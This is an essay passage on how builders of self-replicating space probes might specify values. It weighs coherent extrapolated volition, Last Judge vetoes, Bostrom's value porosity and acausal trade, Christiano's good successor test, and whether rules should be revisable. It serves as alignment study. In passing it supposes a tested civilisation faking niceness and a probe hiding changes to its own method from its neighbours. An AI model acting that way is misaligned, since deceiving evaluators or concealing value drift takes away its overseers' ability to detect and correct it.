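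The probes' models of human voters would also be out of date, since by the time the probes crossed the galaxy, those people would have died six million years earlier. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. If the builders checked their probes' future verdicts and rejected whatever shocked them, they might remove moral progress along with the mistakes.

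### Whether the wishes converge

People might keep disagreeing however long they reflected. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, could die out completely. The hunter would need years of schooling to reach that question, and a different school might have led him to care about something else. Yudkowsky also uses a hunter-gatherer, Fred, as an example, and accepts that different possible future versions of Fred would write different AIs.

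Others reject the idea of a shared destination. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that humanity has a hidden common goal for an AI to discover, and holds that people have the moralities of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

Yudkowsky answers that reflection should reduce many disagreements, because they depend on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish they did not have. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) adds that the method does not require everyone to agree about everything. A probe needs agreement only about the moon it has reached. People with very different religions might all refuse to poison an inhabited ocean, but they are less likely to agree about a reef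 that has only some features of life.

The order of the questions could also decide the answer. *Embedded Agency* compares a capable AI helping a confused person to an adult helping a toddler achieve its goals. With the right questions, the adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. After a million years of research, a probe would be in much the same position with its builders. On finding a reef, it could first ask its models of them whether they wanted to spare living things and get a yes, then ask whether a self-repairing mineral crust should hold up the mission and get a no.

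If the wishes do not agree, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not force an answer. He would let its programmers try up to about three definitions of "want", because each further attempt gives them another chance to pick the result they like. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen gives them four bits. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only say yes or no.

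These precautions are much weaker on a probe. His young AI would call a programmer when its predictions became too chaotic, but a probe has no programmer to call. A Last Judge could review predictions about imaginary reefs before launch, but couldn't review predictions about a reef nobody had thought of.

Yudkowsky hopes that the first procedure will only have to be good enough for people's extrapolated wishes to design a better one. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the aim as combining the conclusions that humanity might reach on reflection and replacing the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them. But he also says that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. He writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Every later verdict depends on the builders' definition of good reflection, which the method leaves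 unexamined.

### Sending people to decide

The builders could send people instead of predicting what people would say. A Founder probe could grow human settlers at its destination, as Tipler proposed, and have machines raise the first generation. The builders would choose the settlers' genes and upbringing, and the settlers would look at the reef for themselves.

The settlers' upbringing could change their verdict. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, as Hein and Baxter recount, robots raise the first settlers of a planet and supply whatever they ask for. Generations later, their descendants still regard goods as free, because nobody ever thought to restrict them. A novel is not evidence of what real children would do, but it illustrates how an arrangement meant only to feed people could shape their morals. The settlers would also come too late to decide whether to dig the first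 pit, because the probe has to mine before it can build a nursery.

A probe could carry stored human minds, if anyone learns how to make them, and wake them before the digging starts. The theorist Robert Bradbury thought that only artificial intelligences and uploaded humans could fully adapt to space, because spare copies let pure information survive its hazards. A panel of such minds could discuss the reef, ask for more tests and notice a problem that no procedure mentioned. But the builders would choose the panel's members and voting rules, so its judgement would still depend on an unexamined criterion, which is whatever made those people seem suitable to the builders.

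The builders must also decide how much the panel remembers. If its members were awake for ten years at each of 10,000 stars and kept their memories, the panel at the far side of the galaxy would have 100,000 years of experience and might have little in common with the people the builders chose. If every probe started again from the original recordings, the members would stay recognisable, but the same things would surprise them at every star. Each panel could instead read reports from earlier panels without inheriting their memories. This would keep much of the knowledge and reduce the change in character.

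An artificial mind able to reason about ethics would be easier to design for the job and need not feel homesick. Its builders could train it on moral arguments and let it apply them on arrival, but they would still have to teach it what makes an argument good. Yudkowsky points out that a machine needs somebody's idea of wisdom before it can look for the wisest opinion. It could ask people for a definition, use that to predict what wiser versions of them would say, and ask those versions for a better one, though the first definition would still influence the later ones.

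### Asking minds that nobody has met

Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considers what to do if people build a superintelligent AI before they know how to give it good values. His fallback, which he calls a Hail Mary, is to have the AI follow the lead of other superintelligences it believes exist elsewhere, in the hope that some have values close to ours. The paper is about AI on Earth, but a probe could carry the same instruction.

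In the first version, the AI would copy the physical structures that it expects alien superintelligences to build. Aliens might produce works of art, power stations and heaps of waste but value only some of them, so the AI would need a criterion for picking out the relevant ones. It would also need a measure of similarity, since it could not know the structures exactly. Bostrom gives the example of a large human, a small human, and a cylinder with the large one's size and mass. By a crude physical measure, the large human is closer to the cylinder than to the small one. To say why the two humans are more alike, the programmers would have to specify what matters about a person, which is the kind of knowledge they hoped to get from the aliens.

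A second version avoids copying. The AI would imagine showing an alien superintelligence a message describing the AI's situation and asking for a program to run. It would then run the program it predicted the alien would send. The alien would have the difficult task of expressing its values in code. But the AI would need a way to recognise superintelligent agents in its own model of the world, and a definition of what counts as asking them.

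Value porosity, Bostrom's newer idea, gives the aliens a reason to influence the AI and the AI a reason to let them. The programmers make the AI want something that it cannot produce enough of by itself but that others can supply using very few resources. Bostrom's example is a "cookie", perhaps a particular one-megabyte data file, which the AI wants to exist in every region of space the size of our observable universe. Alien superintelligences would make cookies, and in return the AI would use some of its resources as they wished.

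Because the two sides could not exchange messages, each would have to predict what the other would do and keep its side of the bargain because it expected the other to do the same. This is called acausal trade, and nobody knows whether it would work. If it did, the AI would not need to measure how closely anything resembled an alien structure, because a file either matches the recipe or does not. The AI might also recognise a data file without committing to a particular theory of physics, which would avoid some of the problems that a change of ontology causes for words such as "diamond".

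Porous values can also be mixed with other goals. For outcomes with U₁ of zero or more, Bostrom suggests

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

plus a tiny term that matters only when U₁ is about zero. U₁ is the AI's main goal, U₂ is the share of alien AIs that have made a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. Suppose a faulty AI wants only paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. With γ at 0.1, getting another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies raises U by about 0.1 per cent, so the AI would give up as many as 10⁸ galaxies for it. Bostrom's figure is 10⁹, which is ten times too high for that value of γ. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 per cent of the gain, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values get 1 per cent of the say. On the corrected figure, that leaves 100 galaxies for people instead of his thousand.

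The recipe has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess and to make with few resources, yet hard for a civilisation like ours to find. Bostrom explains why the human genome would not work. In a small universe, nobody else would have our genome. A universe big enough to contain another species with nearly the same DNA would also contain AIs seeking almost every other genome. Aliens could then make nearly any genome and some AI would want it, so the cookie would not single out minds like ours.

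He also worries that if the AI counted all superintelligences equally, one of them could cheat by copying itself to gain influence, so he would count only those that arose independently. To limit the number of bidders, he might count only the nearest ones, where "nearest" could include a rough measure of similarity to our own AI. The design would then use a measure of similarity again, but to choose advisers instead of to copy what they build.

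A probe with porous values would still have to predict what its trading partners wanted done with the reef. Their ability to make a cookie shows that they are clever and willing to trade, but not whether they would be kind to reefs. Bostrom would like to filter out the unfriendly ones, but thinks that "an AI with human-friendly values" would be very hard to define in code. He suggests using simpler signs, such as how an AI came into existence. His proposal therefore relies on the builders' unexamined guess about which of those signs go with good values.

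### When to trust an unfamiliar mind

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked in 2018 when we should be content to leave the future to an AI that does not share our aims. He called such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people intend. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a 2023 commentary, explains his distinction between a mind whose suffering matters and a mind whose choices would be good. A probe that met an intelligent animal might have strong reasons not to hurt it but no reason to let the animal decide what happened to a neighbouring moon.

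Christiano imagined growing a civilisation in a simulated world, testing whether it was nice, and handing over control only if it passed. The commentary objects that this plan relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely. The one test he had in mind was whether the civilisation would make the same offer to another civilisation instead of risking extinction. An observer could check this, but the test is narrow. People who deal fairly with those who might return the favour may still quarry a reef for building stone. A civilisation that suspected it was being tested could also pretend to be nice.

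Unfamiliar minds may differ less from us than people fear. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* criticises the common assumption that any AI without careful alignment would have random or alien preferences, such as wanting only paperclips. That criticism is fair for AIs that people build, but it is less reassuring about an AI from another star, which might have no connection with human life.

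An Ambassador probe could meet an alien AI. Hein and Baxter would have people debate and agree on a protocol before launch, to balance the benefits of contact against the danger of revealing Earth's location. They also use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to argue that the probe could not in general prove a more capable alien AI safe, even if it could read the AI's whole program. At most, this rules out a method that works for every program. The alien AI might supply a proof about its own program, and checking a proof is often much easier than finding one, though the probe would still need an exact definition of "safe".

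They also infer that a probe and an alien AI must be competitors because their goals differ. This does not follow. If a probe wants ore and villagers want a dangerous asteroid removed, both could gain if the probe mined the asteroid. The probe can cooperate on this without trusting the villagers' judgement about everything else. If they told it that a nearby moon was lifeless, it should still check, since they might be at war with whoever lived there.

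### How much the probe should be free to change

The builders can read a fixed rule, and neighbouring probes can compare their copies of it to find errors. But the rule keeps giving the same answer in an unseen case, however much the probe learns. With a revisable method, the probe can respond to what it learns, but the method may change into one the builders would reject.

Suppose a probe revises its method at every star and passes the result on, and that each revision has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a change the builders would reject even after hearing the reasons. If no such change is ever reversed, there is about a 63 per cent chance that the method contains at least one by the ten-thousandth star. On average, about 37 per cent of the stars up to that point would be judged by a method containing such a change.

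If every probe instead starts from the original method it had at launch, reads all the observations its ancestors recorded and reworks its verdicts, a bad change at one star does not carry over to the next. The expected share of bad stops falls to 0.01 per cent. Probes can still learn as the evidence grows, and neighbours can still compare their instructions because those stay the same. But a flaw in the original method would recur at every star, and a hostile civilisation could mislead later probes by planting false observations in the records.

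The builders could also make some rules impossible to revise. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any goal depends on them. An AI following extrapolated wishes might conclude that an idealised humanity would approve of a kind lie. The floor would forbid the lie whatever the extrapolation predicted. On a probe, it would help stop a changed mind from hiding the change from its neighbours. It would not save the reef, since an honest, accurate and competent probe could report that it was about to mine the reef and then do so.

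The probe could also carry several criteria at once. Bostrom gives the example of people who want the world to contain duck-like things, but do not know whether that means things that walk like ducks or things that quack like them. Picking one meaning at random gives them a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing they value, while rewarding both ensures they get something. Similarly, builders who could not decide whether inherited variation or self-repair was the mark of life could have the probe spare anything with either. If each feature independently occurred on 10 per cent of moons, the probe would have to avoid 19 per cent of them, which it could do without difficulty when there are plenty of asteroids.

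The builders might also require more support for some revisions than for others. Yudkowsky suggested that it should be easier for predicted wishes to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when present-day people could not understand the reasons. He had second thoughts within days, because such a rule might make it too hard to replace a poor starting procedure. Under this rule, a probe could stop mining a reef because of a doubtful argument, but it would need a strong and comprehensible one to start mining a protected reef. However, it could also decide not to deflect an asteroid because of a doubtful argument.

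The probe could handle both cases by choosing whichever action a better-informed probe could still reverse. It would leave the reef alone, since somebody could mine it later, and deflect the asteroid, since nobody could bring the villagers back. Christiano argues similarly for an AI that does what people intend, because it leaves them time to think. But every pit the probe digs permanently destroys the exact arrangement of the rock there. The probe needs a criterion for which differences are worth preserving before it can decide that this loss does not matter and the loss of a reef does.
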